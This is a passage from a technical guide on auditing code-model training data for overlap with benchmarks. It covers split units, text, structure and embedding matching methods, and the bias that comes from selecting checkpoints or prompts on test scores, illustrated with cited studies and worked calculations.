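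*AUXSPEC* also shows why a new user of a model needs the list of identifiers. Wang and colleagues took problems for reinforcement learning from both the training and test splits of TACO. This doesn't invalidate their own results, which don't include a TACO score. But anyone who later tests the released models on TACO could be using problems the models were trained on.

### Choosing what to keep together

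After merging, the auditor must decide which items to keep on the same side of the split. Keeping copies together is the minimum, and larger groups protect against more leakage.

| Unit | What stays on one side | What this protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Every copy of a problem | Testing on a training problem under another name |
| Contest | Every problem from one round | Published explanations that cover a whole round; related problems within it |
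| Repository | Every task made from one codebase | Knowledge of that project's code and conventions |
| Family | Every version of a problem, with different limits, wording or subtasks | Reuse of a known solution with small changes |

Families are common on contest sites. *Predicting Tags For Programming Tasks by Combining Textual And Source Code Data* (2023), a study of 5,981 Codeforces problems, found that nearly identical statements often belong to versions of one problem with different limits on input size, time or memory. A program that tries every possibility may pass the easy version, while the hard version needs a more efficient algorithm. A solution to the hard version will usually solve the easy one too, so training on the hard version leaks the easy one. Training on the easy version leaks less, because it reveals the task but not the efficient algorithm.

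In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) split their 3,219 reinforcement learning problems by parent problem, because the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) divides its problems into subtasks with different limits. This kept all subtasks of a problem together in either training or validation. They aimed for about one validation problem from each competition and year, so training probably includes other problems from the same contest for many validation problems. That is reasonable for picking a checkpoint, but they were stricter for the final tests and excluded every 2025 IOI and ICPC problem from training.

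*BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) splits its data by repository. It creates debugging tasks by using a language model to insert bugs into working machine learning projects, and has 6,674 faulty variants from 222 repositories. Variants of one repository share most of their code, so if some were in training and others in the test, a model could learn the correct code from one variant and restore it in another. The benchmark therefore uses 22 repositories, and the other 200 form the training pool.

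Within that pool, they held out another 37 repositories by computing a hash of each task's name and taking the lowest fifth in each group of sources. A hash is a number that looks random but is always the same for the same name, so this rule prevents anyone from picking convenient repositories. They also published a table of overlaps between their training and validation sets, the 37 held-out tasks and the benchmark, and every count in it is zero.

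The zero overlap counts come from comparing dataset names, so they could miss the same data listed under two names. The training tasks include "bbc-news" and "arabic-customer-reviews", while the 37 held-out tasks include "bbc-news-articles" and "arabic-company-reviews". Each pair may use the same data or only similar data, and comparing the files would show which. These pairs do not affect the benchmark, which Wu and colleagues state shares no repository, code or dataset with training.

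"Held-out" has two meanings in *BuggyMLE*. During reinforcement learning, the validation tasks contain new bugs in repositories that the model is training on. Wu and colleagues say this measures performance on "unseen defects within familiar codebases". The benchmark tests the model on new repositories. Training raised the share of single-bug benchmark tasks that the model fully repaired from 13.6% to 72.7%, and familiarity with the training repositories can't explain that gain.

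### Separating training and test by site

Problems can also be traced to their contest site, a larger unit still. In *CodeHacker*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that writes test inputs to expose errors in contest programs. They added these inputs to CodeContests+, a version of CodeContests with improved tests, and used the result to train Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning. They evaluated the trained model on 287 AtCoder problems from LiveCodeBench, and argue that there is "effectively zero overlap" between the training and test problems because the training problems all came from Codeforces.

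If the site labels are correct, this rules out the simplest leak, a test problem that also appears in the training data under the same identifier. It also keeps the model from gaining an advantage by learning the test site's usual wording and input format.

The labels need checking, though, because CodeContests includes AtCoder problems. Shi and colleagues say in one part of their paper that they randomly selected 2,000 problems from CodeContests+, and in another that they trained only on Codeforces problems. Both can be true, and a list of problem identifiers would show whether they are. For CodeContests and LiveCodeBench, dates give better protection against overlap than sites do. The CodeContests training data were public by July 2021, while *A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) dates the LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 onwards.

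Even with correct labels, separating data by site does not prevent all overlap. The same problem can appear on more than one site, because Luogu mirrors other sites and the Codeforces Gym hosts outside contests. Two sites can also independently set the same standard task, such as finding the shortest route through a grid. The statements may share no wording, yet the same program solves both with small changes to how it reads its input.

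The base model is a bigger gap, because its developers may have trained it on material from both sites. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) lists GitHub repositories that Purdue University checks when it suspects students of copying solutions. One has solutions for "all of the online judges", and another covers Kattis, HackerRank, Google Code Jam and Codility. The list doesn't show whether Qwen3-4B trained on AtCoder solutions, so the base model's entry stays "unknown" even if the sites are kept apart during reinforcement learning.

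A small overlap could matter in this case. The percentages that Shi and colleagues report imply that the base model solved 122 of the 287 problems on the first attempt, compared with 126 after training with the earlier tests and 134 after training with the new ones. A dozen leaked problems could account for the whole gain over the base model. The comparison between the two trained models is safer. Both started from the same base model, and if they also trained on the same problems, any overlap should have helped both. The eight-problem difference would then come from the better tests or from chance.

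### Generated data and teacher models

Problems and solutions written by a language model have no contest number, so the auditor has to record how they were made. The record should list the seed problems (the existing problems the model started from), the generating model (often called the teacher), and what is known about the teacher's own exposure.

The risk is smaller when the teacher only solves existing problems. Each solution can then carry the identifier of its seed problem, and removing a test problem from the seeds also removes its solutions. Ficek and colleagues excluded the evaluation problems from the seeds, then had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million worked solutions for their smaller model. They name the teacher, but its name doesn't show which evaluation problems it had already seen.

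That exposure can also affect the choice of teacher. For their competition system, Ficek and colleagues switched to GLM-5.2, which scored 66.0% on IOI 2025 against 55.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and wrote shorter answers. If GLM-5.2 had trained on those problems, its score would have overstated its ability. On IOI 2026, the system scored 535.4 out of 600, above the best human score of 498.27. Exposure could not have inflated this result, because the system attempted the problems before they were public.

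When a teacher model invents new problems, the seed list is much weaker evidence, because a teacher that has memorised a test problem can produce a reworded version of it from any seed. The stone-stacking exercise in evol-instruct may have arisen this way. An entry of "none" for invented problems therefore requires comparing the finished problems with the test.

Many projects use several models to produce their data, and each belongs in the record:

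| Generated data | Seeds | Models that wrote or selected the data | Those models' exposure to the final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications and programs in *AUXSPEC* | LeetCode and Codeforces problems | Kimi-K3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.8-27B | Unknown for Verina |
| Recorded repairs in *BuggyMLE* | Repositories with planted bugs | Five Gemini and Claude models, Qwen3.8-27B | Unknown for the public competitions behind the benchmark |
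| Worked solutions by Ficek and colleagues | Contest problems | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 | Unknown for IOI 2025; none for IOI 2026, which was not yet public |

Qwen3.8-27B needs a longer entry in the *BuggyMLE* row. It supplied 411 of the recorded repairs, but Wu and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on examples from other teachers, so it may have inherited some of those teachers' exposure. In *AUXSPEC*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the outputs of other models. A judge, like a difficulty filter, affects which examples remain, and a judge that has memorised benchmark answers may favour examples that resemble those answers.

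## Matching training problems against held-out problems

The auditor can use identifiers to fill in the entries only for problems that still have them. Coursework exercises without a link and problems that a model invented have no contest number, so the auditor has to compare their text or code. The methods range from an exact lookup that takes seconds to a person reading two statements side by side, and each misses copies that another would catch.

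Auditors need to search for problem statements and solutions separately, because training data can contain either without the other. A search for statements alone can justify an entry of "none" only for statements.

### Identifiers and exact text

Comparing identifiers is the check that takes the least effort. Once every item has a canonical identifier, a program can list those that occur in both the training data and the final test. This finds even heavily reworded copies if they kept their identifier, but misses copies whose identifier is new, wrong or missing.

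Normalised hashes catch many of those. The auditor converts each statement to lower case, reduces every run of spaces and line breaks to a single space, and gives equivalent Unicode characters one form. A hash function such as SHA-256 then turns each statement into a short code. Different texts almost never share a code, so a program can look up a held-out problem among millions of training problems without comparing every pair. But changing a single word produces a different code. In its comparison with LiveCodeBench, *Rufus-Air* hashed only the first 400 characters of each statement, which also catches copies with a different ending but still misses copies with a new opening sentence.

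Matching identifiers alone can miss problems shared between training and test data. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) trained a model to judge whether a specification written for a logic solver means the same as a trusted reference version. The model sees only the problem in English and the specification. The test set has 950 rows, each with one specification, and covers 197 problems. No test identifier occurs in the training data, but when the group compared normalised statements, 298 of the 950 rows (31.4%) had a statement that also occurred in training. In 44 of these rows, the specification was also identical to one in the training data. The group had assembled its data in two passes, and 34 statements had received new identifiers along the way.

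The overlap covers 31.4% of the rows but only 35 of the 197 problems (18%), because most problems have several specifications. An auditor should report both figures.

The overlap had little effect on the result. Singh and colleagues measure performance by AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen correct specification a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.955 on the 652 unmatched rows and 0.961 on all 950. On the matched rows it was 0.982, so those were easier. The effect was probably small because seeing a statement in training does not reveal whether a particular specification fits it. The difference of 0.006 is small compared with the model's lead over the best competing method, which scored 0.863 in the same test. But it is about as large as the gap between the group's own two versions of the model, which scored 0.956 and 0.961.

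One passage of the paper still describes the training and test problems as "strictly disjoint", but an appendix gives the full count of the overlap. An exposure table would need the entry "none by identifier; statement seen for 298 of 950 rows". The group itself advises removing duplicates by normalised text before splitting the data.

### Shared sequences

Auditors find partial copies by counting the n-grams that two texts share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. The phrase "return the sum of the odd numbers" has seven words and therefore three 5-grams, the first of which is "return the sum of the". A program normalises both texts, lists the distinct n-grams in each and converts the number they share into a score.

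Two scores are common. If A is the set of n-grams in the held-out statement and B the set in the training text, then

Jaccard overlap = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

where |A ∩ B| is the number of n-grams in both sets and |A ∪ B| is the number in at least one of them. Suppose the held-out statement has 40 distinct 5-grams, the training statement has 50, and they share 15. Together they have 40 + 50 − 15 = 75 distinct 5-grams, so the Jaccard overlap is 15/75 = 0.20. The containment of the held-out statement in the training statement is 15/40 = 0.375. In the other direction it is 15/50 = 0.30, so a report should state the direction.

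Jaccard overlap works well for texts of similar length, and *HARDTESTGEN* uses a Jaccard threshold of 0.7 to find reposted contest problems. Jaccard overlap fails when a short problem sits inside a long document. If a tutorial with 4,000 distinct 5-grams contains all 40 from a held-out statement, the containment is 1.00 but the Jaccard overlap is only 40/4,000 = 0.01. Containment is therefore better for searching files or long conversations.

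Both scores depend on exact wording. A 44-word statement has at most 40 distinct 5-grams, and changing every fifth word, eight words in all, removes all of them. Translating the statement or giving it a new cover story does the same. Longer sequences produce fewer coincidental matches, but small edits disrupt them more easily.

*Rufus-Air* found no LiveCodeBench problem that shared five runs of 60 characters with any of its reinforcement learning problems. An unbroken copy of 64 characters, about eleven words, contains five such runs, so the check would catch almost any copied sentence of that length. However, half of the training problems (14,743 of 29,405) come from EvolveCoder, a collection of problems rewritten from TACO, APPS, Codeforces and other sources, and text matching is weakest on rewritten problems.

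For the same model's nine million fine-tuning examples, the developers used a method that takes less computation. They took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each benchmark item and searched for them in every training conversation. If at least half of an item's phrases occurred in a conversation, they removed that conversation. This estimates containment from a sample of phrases, with a threshold of 0.5. The screen removed 3,529 examples, of which 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and came from a single synthetic dataset.

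The developers do not list LiveCodeBench among the benchmarks they screened the fine-tuning data against, although that data contains almost 800,000 code examples. In an exposure table, the LiveCodeBench column could have "none, by 60-character matching" in the row for reinforcement learning data but would need "unknown" in the row for fine-tuning data. Readers could easily miss this difference if the developers had said only that they had screened their data.

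### Choosing a threshold

The auditor has to choose a threshold at which a similarity score counts as a match. The pair above, with a containment of 0.375, is a match at a threshold of 0.3 but not at 0.5. Lowering the threshold catches more reworded copies but also flags more pairs that only share stock phrases. Researchers describe this trade-off using recall, the share of true copies that the method flags, and precision, the share of flagged pairs that are true copies.

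Short texts cause many of the false alarms. In *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise*, Chesnokov and Mingazov (2026) built a test for models that find existing code in answer to a question. The code is in the programming language of 1C:Enterprise, a business software platform. They compared the test with 784,057 training examples whose questions a model had written. In one part of the test, 46 of 530 questions (8.68%) exactly matched a training question, but all 46 were generic titles of at most twelve words, such as "Copy an array" and "Path to a file". No test question appeared in training together with its own code.

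Chesnokov and Mingazov's n-gram check could not separate these titles from real copies. It used 13-grams, which texts with fewer than 13 words don't have, so they compared short texts as a whole and flagged the same 46 again. Skipping short texts would have avoided the false alarms but missed real copies of short problems. Recording whether the question, the code or both had matched helped more. Only the code had matched for 14.15% of the examples, often because of standard lines that recur in many programs. Only the question had matched for 6.60%, and both had matched for 2.08%, which is the group to read first.

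Standard code can produce far larger match counts. In the *Rufus-Air* screen, 11,874 training examples matched SWE-bench Verified. The developers traced these matches to generic testing code in a single task, judged them harmless and kept the examples. An automatic rule would have discarded all of these useful examples, and publishing the count without an explanation would have suggested massive contamination.

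The right threshold depends on what happens to the flagged items. When a developer is cleaning training data, a false alarm removes only one training problem, so a low threshold makes sense. *ReMaRL* took this approach, setting aside 156 uncertain or elementary problems. An auditor who wants to claim that a model has seen 156 test problems needs much stronger evidence for each. For an entry of "none", the main danger is a missed copy, so recall matters most.

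A threshold chosen after the scores are known is suspect, because it could have been picked to give zero matches. In *CodeAssay*, Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026) fixed a threshold of 0.70 in advance, then compared 185 new Python tasks with all 1,138 problems in HumanEval and MBPP. They used a standard Python tool to compute the score, which is twice the number of characters in matching blocks divided by the combined length of the two texts. The highest score was 0.48 for task descriptions and 0.64 for solutions.

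Publishing the highest scores helps readers who prefer another threshold. A reader who prefers 0.60 can see that at least one solution would exceed it and ask to see the pair. Siddeeq and colleagues claim only that they found no evidence that their tasks derive from those two benchmarks. They add that the check can't rule out overlap in meaning, overlap with other sources, or the presence of the tasks in a model's training data.

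A threshold fixed early can still be poor. An auditor can test it by rewording a few held-out problems by hand, adding them to the training problems and counting how many the matching method finds.

### Comparing the structure of programs

An auditor can compare solutions by their syntax, which isn't possible with problem statements. Renaming every variable changes most of a program's text but not how it works. A parser can convert the program into a syntax tree, which records its structure, for example a function containing a condition that compares two lengths. The auditor then removes the names and spacing and compares sequences of tree elements instead of words. This catches renamed and reformatted copies, but it misses solutions that use a different algorithm and can't handle code that doesn't parse.

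Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, made an early measurement by combining text and structure. They searched for the reference solutions of HumanEval and of the 500 MBPP test problems in two open collections of training data. One was the GitHub part of the Pile, and the other was the Python part of StarCoderData. Their procedure had four steps:

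1. Slide a window as long as the reference solution through the training files, one character at a time. Score each passage by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.
2. Keep the 500 passages with the highest scores.
3. Compare the structure of these passages with the reference solution, using Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in student programs.
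4. Take the higher of the two scores.

They compared structure for only 500 passages per problem to limit computation. They estimated that even the text search for MBPP would take 520,000 processor hours across all the Python files in StarCoderData.

Each score caught copies that the other missed. One training file contained an MBPP solution almost word for word, but with most of its lines commented out. It scored 91 on text and 0 on structure, because a parser ignores comments. Another MBPP solution checks whether all the numbers in a list are different. Its closest match, a function called is_simple that makes the same comparison on a graph, scored 79 on text and 93 on structure. That match also shows the limits of the method, since whoever wrote is_simple was probably not solving the MBPP problem.

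The share of problems with a match depends heavily on the threshold:

| Benchmark and training data | Score of 100 | Score above 90 | Score above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP in the Pile | 3.6% | 6.9% | 11.4% |
| MBPP in StarCoderData | 20.8% | 32.2% | 50.8% |
| HumanEval in the Pile | 12.2% | 15.9% | 29.9% |
| HumanEval in StarCoderData | 18.9% | 39.6% | 63.4% |

Riddell and colleagues counted a solution as seen only if it scored 100, which gives the range of 3.6% to 20.8%. Lowering the threshold to 80 more than triples the figure for HumanEval in StarCoderData. StarCoderData comes from the Stack, a larger collection whose developers had already used string matching to remove text from both benchmarks, but this evidently left many copies behind.

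The perfect matches seem to have helped the models. StarCoderBase-15.5B, which had trained on StarCoderData, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in that dataset and 33.8% of the others. To check whether the matched problems were simply easier, Riddell and colleagues looked at CodeGen-NL-16B, which had trained on the Pile. It solved 11.5% of the same 104 problems and 21.7% of the others, so the matched problems were harder for a model without that exposure.

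The counts can still be too low or too high. Each problem has many correct solutions, but the search used only one, so it missed the others. Very short solutions can make the counts too high. One MBPP problem asks for the closest number smaller than n, and its solution just returns n − 1. Similar code occurs at least ten times in the training data, as one would expect for a one-line function, yet StarCoderBase still got the problem wrong. The group searched only for solutions, so an auditor can use the results for "solution seen" but not for "statement seen".

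### Searching by meaning

An embedding model can find reworded problem statements, even those that share no 5-gram with the original. It turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The auditor computes these lists for all training and held-out problems, then retrieves the training problems closest to each held-out one. This method can miss a copy in which the task is hidden behind a new story. It also flags many pairs that share a topic but require different programs, so someone has to review the results.

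*Rufus-Air* searched its fine-tuning data for mathematics and science test questions using both text matching and embeddings. Checking every 8-word phrase found 26 contaminated pairs. The embedding search, followed by manual review of the closest matches, found another 42. The text search therefore missed more than half of the 68 confirmed pairs, even though most of them were exact or lightly reformatted copies. The developers removed 658 examples, including borderline cases.

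*TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) grades the overlap between coding tasks with four labels instead of a yes or no. Two tasks are functionally identical if their solutions are interchangeable, as with two differently worded requests for the largest number in a list. They are nearly identical if one is a minor variant of the other, for example if it also asks for the number's position. Tasks with shared logic have different goals but use the same central idea. All other pairs are unrelated.

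The system works in four stages:

1. A language model rewrites every task description into the same format, with the goal, input, output and constraints set out separately.
2. An embedding model scores each pair of tasks. The system labels pairs at 0.9 or above functionally identical and pairs at 0.6 or below unrelated.
3. A language model reads the pairs in between and chooses one of the four labels.
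4. A final screen drops pairs in which either task is trivial, such as adding up a list.

Di and colleagues used 225 labelled pairs to set the two thresholds, choosing the lower one to lose few real overlaps and the upper one to admit few false ones. They tested the system on 540 other pairs from three benchmarks (HumanEval, MBPP and LiveCodeBench) and three fine-tuning datasets. Two people had labelled each pair independently, and they disagreed on some. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

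With GPT-5 as the language model, the system reached an F1 of 0.91 on the four labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, with 1 as the best possible value. Other language models scored between 0.72 and 0.81. Di and colleagues also merged the three kinds of overlap into one category, to allow a comparison with earlier methods:

| Method | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
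| TRACER | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| Text and program structure (adapted from Riddell and colleagues) | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Word matching (ROOTS) | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Judgment by a language model (LLM Decontaminator) | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

The comparison partly reflects the test's broad definition of overlap. Of the 265 overlapping pairs, 128 share only their logic, and a method designed to find copies would miss most of those. LLM Decontaminator missed five in six overlaps but had no false positives, which suggests that it applies a stricter standard as well as being weaker at detection. The most important labels for an auditor looking for copies are "functionally identical" and "nearly identical", on which TRACER with GPT-5 scored 0.96 and 0.85 respectively.

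The recall figure is also somewhat inflated. Di and colleagues drew their test pairs only from those that an embedding model had scored above 0.5, and they used the same model in the system's second stage. If that model gives a disguised copy a very low score, the system misses the copy, but the test also excludes it, so the miss doesn't lower the measured recall.

Experiments that removed individual stages can help in designing a cheaper check. Using embedding thresholds alone, without a language model to read the pairs, reduced F1 from 0.91 to 0.37 on the four labels and from 0.92 to 0.58 on the merged ones. Leaving out the embedding stage barely changed the accuracy, but the language model then had to read 171,654 pairs instead of 13,489, which raised the cost from $129 to $1,636. Embedding scores are therefore good for choosing which pairs to read but poor for labelling them. Without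 the rewriting stage, F1 fell to 0.72.

The final screen removed 18.6% of the pairs that the system had labelled as overlaps, and F1 fell to 0.74 without it. But the screen can also remove real copies of easy exercises, and HumanEval and MBPP contain many easy exercises. An auditor should list the screened-out pairs separately instead of deleting them.

### Review by people

A reader can weigh evidence that a single score ignores. For example, *ReMaRL* found a near-duplicate of HumanEval/117 in its KodCode training data. The two problems have different reference solutions, so comparing program structure might have missed the match. But they share a function name, a rule for choosing words and an example, which together could hardly be a coincidence.

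*ReMaRL* calls this one problem a high-confidence near-duplicate, but calls the 156 problems it removed from training only candidates. Removing them shrank the training set only slightly, since about 9,100 problems remained after this screen and a check that the reference solutions passed their tests. *ReMaRL* left HumanEval unchanged, so its scores on that benchmark remain comparable with other people's.

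*ReMaRL* inspected other projects' public code to check their procedures, but this doesn't match training problems against held-out ones. Only two of the four projects had released the code that loads their KodCode problems, and that code can't show which problems a model actually trained on. *ReMaRL* recorded the exact version it inspected, so later readers can tell whether the developers have since changed it.

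Reviewers, including language models, also make mistakes. Di and colleagues examined 59 pairs that GPT-5 had mislabelled. In about half of them, it had missed the central idea behind the tasks and relied on surface details. In more than a third, it had confused neighbouring labels, often "nearly identical" with "shared logic". A person should therefore read at least the pairs with those two labels and a random sample of the pairs that the model called unrelated.

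### A recommended sequence of checks

It makes sense to start with the checks that need little compute, because each one removes obvious copies before the more intensive checks begin. The auditor should run the whole sequence separately for each row of the exposure table that contains training data.

| Check | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifiers | Look for canonical identifiers that occur on both sides | Number of shared identifiers; number of items without one |
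| 2. Normalised hashes | Compare whole statements, then whole solutions | Normalisation rules; matches counted by problem and by row |
| 3. Shared n-grams | Compute the containment of each held-out statement in the training texts | Length and unit of the n-grams; direction; threshold and when it was chosen; highest score below it; treatment of short texts |
| 4. Program structure | Compare solutions after removing names and formatting | Tool and threshold; number of programs that it could not parse; number of reference solutions per problem |
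| 5. Embedding search | Retrieve the closest training problems for each held-out problem | Embedding model and version; number of neighbours or lowest score accepted |
| 6. Review | Read the pairs from checks 3 to 5 and label them | Who or what did the reading; definition of each label; counts, including uncertain cases; agreement between reviewers |

For check 5, taking a fixed number of neighbours for each held-out problem is safer than setting a minimum score, because it ensures that every problem has some pairs to read. Twenty neighbours for each of 200 held-out problems makes 4,000 pairs. A language model can read them all at little cost, and a person can check a sample.

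The developer should remove confirmed copies from the training data before training starts. If copies are found later, the developer can still rescore the model on the clean subset, which contains only the held-out problems with no known exposure. In either case, the auditor should publish the matched pairs with their scores and labels, so that others can apply a different threshold without repeating the search.

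The results of all six checks fit into one entry. The entry for a fine-tuning dataset that passes them might read: "None found. No shared identifiers (312 items had no identifier) and no identical statements or solutions. Highest 5-gram containment 0.31; no structural match above 80. One reviewer read the 20 nearest training problems for each test problem and found no near-duplicates."

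## Keeping held-out problems out of selection and tuning

A team that trains on fully decontaminated data can still inflate its HumanEval score by running ten checkpoints on the benchmark and publishing the best result. The same thing happens when a team uses test scores to choose the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model), the prompt wording, the mixture of training data, or the confidence threshold at which a verifier accepts a program.

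Reading a model's failures can have the same effect. Someone who notices that the model keeps mishandling empty lists can add an instruction about them. Mohsin and colleagues similarly designed their method around a diagnostic study of SWE-bench Verified.

### Records of test use

Text matching can't detect any of this, because no text passes from the test to the model. Only the choice does, and picking one of ten checkpoints conveys at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information, less than it takes to specify one letter of the alphabet. Even someone with full access to the training data and the finished model couldn't tell how many other checkpoints the team had tried. The auditor needs records of what the team did:

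| Record | Contents | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Dated configurations | Settings, prompts, thresholds and data mixture for each run | Whether anything changed after the first test score |
| Run logs | Date, checkpoint, problem set and score of every evaluation, including abandoned runs | Which scores the team had seen before each choice |
| Count of test evaluations | Number of systems scored on the final test, including automatic evaluations during training | How many candidates the published system competed against |
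| Fixed final run | Checkpoint, prompt, scaffold and number of attempts, written down before the run | Whether the published score comes from that run |

A log that the evaluation software writes automatically is more reliable than one reconstructed from memory. But HumanEval, MBPP and SWE-bench are public, so a developer can always run them on another machine, and the logged number of runs is only a minimum.

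### How much the best of ten exaggerates

The count of test evaluations matters because it allows a rough estimate of the bias. Suppose a model's true pass@1 is 70%, meaning that it would solve 70% of an endless supply of similar problems. On a benchmark of 164 problems, its score will differ from 70% by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of that difference, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 164) ≈ 0.0358, or about 3.6 percentage points.

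Now suppose the team has ten candidates whose true pass@1 is 70%. Some will be lucky on these problems and some unlucky, and the team reports the luckiest. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected exaggeration is therefore

1.54 × 3.58 ≈ 5.5 points.

The team would expect to report 75.5%, about nine extra problems, although no candidate is better than any other.

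Real candidates are rarely independent. Ten checkpoints from one training run solve mostly the same problems, so an easy set of problems raises all their scores together. That shared luck doesn't affect which checkpoint wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the luck that differs between candidates adds bias. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, its standard deviation is √(1 − ρ) times the standard error. With ρ = 0.8, the expected exaggeration is

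1.54 × 3.58 × √0.2 ≈ 2.5 points.

The same calculation gives these figures, in percentage points, for other numbers of candidates and for a benchmark of 500 problems:

| Candidates | 164 problems, independent | 164 problems, correlation 0.8 | 500 problems, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 4.0 | 2.3 |

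These figures apply when the candidates are equally good, their scores roughly follow a normal distribution, every pair of candidates' scores is equally correlated, the problems are like a random sample from a larger population, and each candidate attempts each problem once. Averaging over many attempts removes some of the noise, but not the part that comes from the choice of problems. If one candidate is better than the rest, some of its lead is real and the exaggeration is smaller.

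Matton and colleagues had only indirect evidence of this kind of overfitting in code models. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, comes closer to measuring it by rescoring the same training runs, on mathematics and code, under different rules for choosing a checkpoint. Picking peak checkpoints instead of stopping every run at the same point added an average of 1.98 points for the existing methods and 1.71 for the new ones. Part of that gain may be real, because a model can get worse if training goes on too long. But in several comparisons where methods were less than a point apart, the rule changed which one scored higher. According to the paper, most publications in its field don't specify their rule.

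Choosing prompts has a similar effect. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used software to search for better prompts for eleven open models on mathematics and law questions. When they scored the winning prompt on the same questions they had used to pick it, the score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search method.

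Those figures probably overstate the bias. The reference weights all the shortlisted prompts almost equally. For example, two prompts that score 30% and 40% get weights of 0.48 and 0.52. The gap therefore includes the real benefit of using a good prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also tried picking the prompt on one part of the questions and scoring it on the rest. Picking and scoring on the same questions gave scores only 0.2 to 1.8 points higher, which is a better estimate of the bias.

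### Separate development problems

A development set removes the bias because luck on one set of problems doesn't carry over to another. If the team picks the best of ten candidates on 164 development problems, the winner's development score will still be about 5.5 points too high. But the team then runs only the winner on the final test, where its expected score is 70%, the true value.

The final score still has a standard error of 3.6 points. The two sets must also share no problems or near-duplicates, and the team must not choose again after seeing the final score. If the development set is small, the team may pick a mediocre candidate, but the final score is still a fair estimate of that candidate's ability.

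*Credit Where It Matters* (2026), which trains agents to work on the command line, picks the checkpoint with the best score on validation tasks from the training pool and keeps Terminal-Bench for the final evaluation. It selects checkpoints for the rival methods in the same way, so a method that got worse late in training can still be evaluated at its best earlier checkpoint.

#### Dev-150 and Final-945

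Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, describe such a split more fully. They train a model to reproduce an image by writing a program in TikZ, a language for drawing figures, and then correcting the program after seeing its output. Of their 1,095 evaluation examples, they set aside 150 (Dev-150) for choosing a checkpoint and comparing variants of the method, and kept the other 945 (Final-945) for the final evaluation.

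They compared six checkpoints on Dev-150 and picked the one saved after 100 training iterations. With a rule that keeps the better of the model's two programs, 97.3% of its figures rendered without an error. They then kept both the checkpoint and the rule unchanged for Final-945, where the rate was 94.2%. Selection may explain part of the 3.1-point difference. Chance could also explain much of it, since the standard error for 150 examples is about 1.9 points at a rate of 94.2%. The sets also differ slightly, as 55% of Dev-150 comes from arXiv, against 48% of Final-945. Whatever the cause, the Final-945 figure is the better estimate of how well the system works.

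The split keeps the choice of checkpoint and the rule for choosing between programs from biasing the final score. It can't show what was in the base model's training data, although every example comes from a 2026 record and is newer than that model. The two sets may also contain closely related examples, since one research paper may contain several figures in the same style. An auditor should check whether figures from the same paper are all in the same set.

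An appendix also gives Final-945 results for the checkpoint saved after 125 iterations. With a single attempt, 93.5% of its figures rendered, compared with 92.7% for the chosen checkpoint. Tian and colleagues kept their original choice, so the extra evaluation added no bias. The count of test evaluations should still include it, because readers can't otherwise tell whether it was only reported for comparison or could have changed the choice of checkpoint.

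#### Reserving a tenth of each benchmark

A development set can also come from the target benchmark itself. *Dataset Mismatch Matters in Group Relative Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves 10% of each benchmark for feedback and checkpoint selection and tests on the other 90%. Most of its experiments use mathematics, but the one on code trains a small Qwen model on CodeContests and tests it on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add tests to HumanEval and MBPP.

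The reserved problems here help to pick a checkpoint. The model also attempts them during training, and the results determine which CodeContests problems it practises more often. The reserved problems are never training examples, but because they influence training, their column in an exposure table needs the entry "results used to weight training problems" as well as "score used for a choice".

Neither process uses the other 90% of the problems. On those problems, the method averaged 62.2% across the two benchmarks, compared with 60.9% for a competing method that used the reserved problems only to choose a checkpoint. The lead on HumanEval+ was 1.6 points, which is two or three problems out of about 148, so this experiment alone is weak evidence that the method is better.

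Because the reserved problems come from the same benchmark as the test, the model can also adapt to the benchmark's style and typical tasks. The result is relevant to a user who has a sample of the tasks they care about, but less informative about how the model would do on an unfamiliar benchmark.

In the mathematics experiments, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues also appear to have used test problems to choose the value of a setting that discourages wasted attempts. They tried several values and adopted 0.25, and the accuracies they list for that value are identical to figures they use elsewhere as test results. This can't have mattered much, since accuracy changed little between neighbouring values. A log of test evaluations would show whether they compared the values on test problems.

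The same log could also explain why the method's accuracy in a side comparison is equal to or above its five-run average in all six settings that have both figures. In one setting, for example, the side comparison gives 50.9% and the average is 50.3%. An auditor should ask whether the side comparison uses single runs and, if so, how the team picked them.

### Selection compared with other leaks

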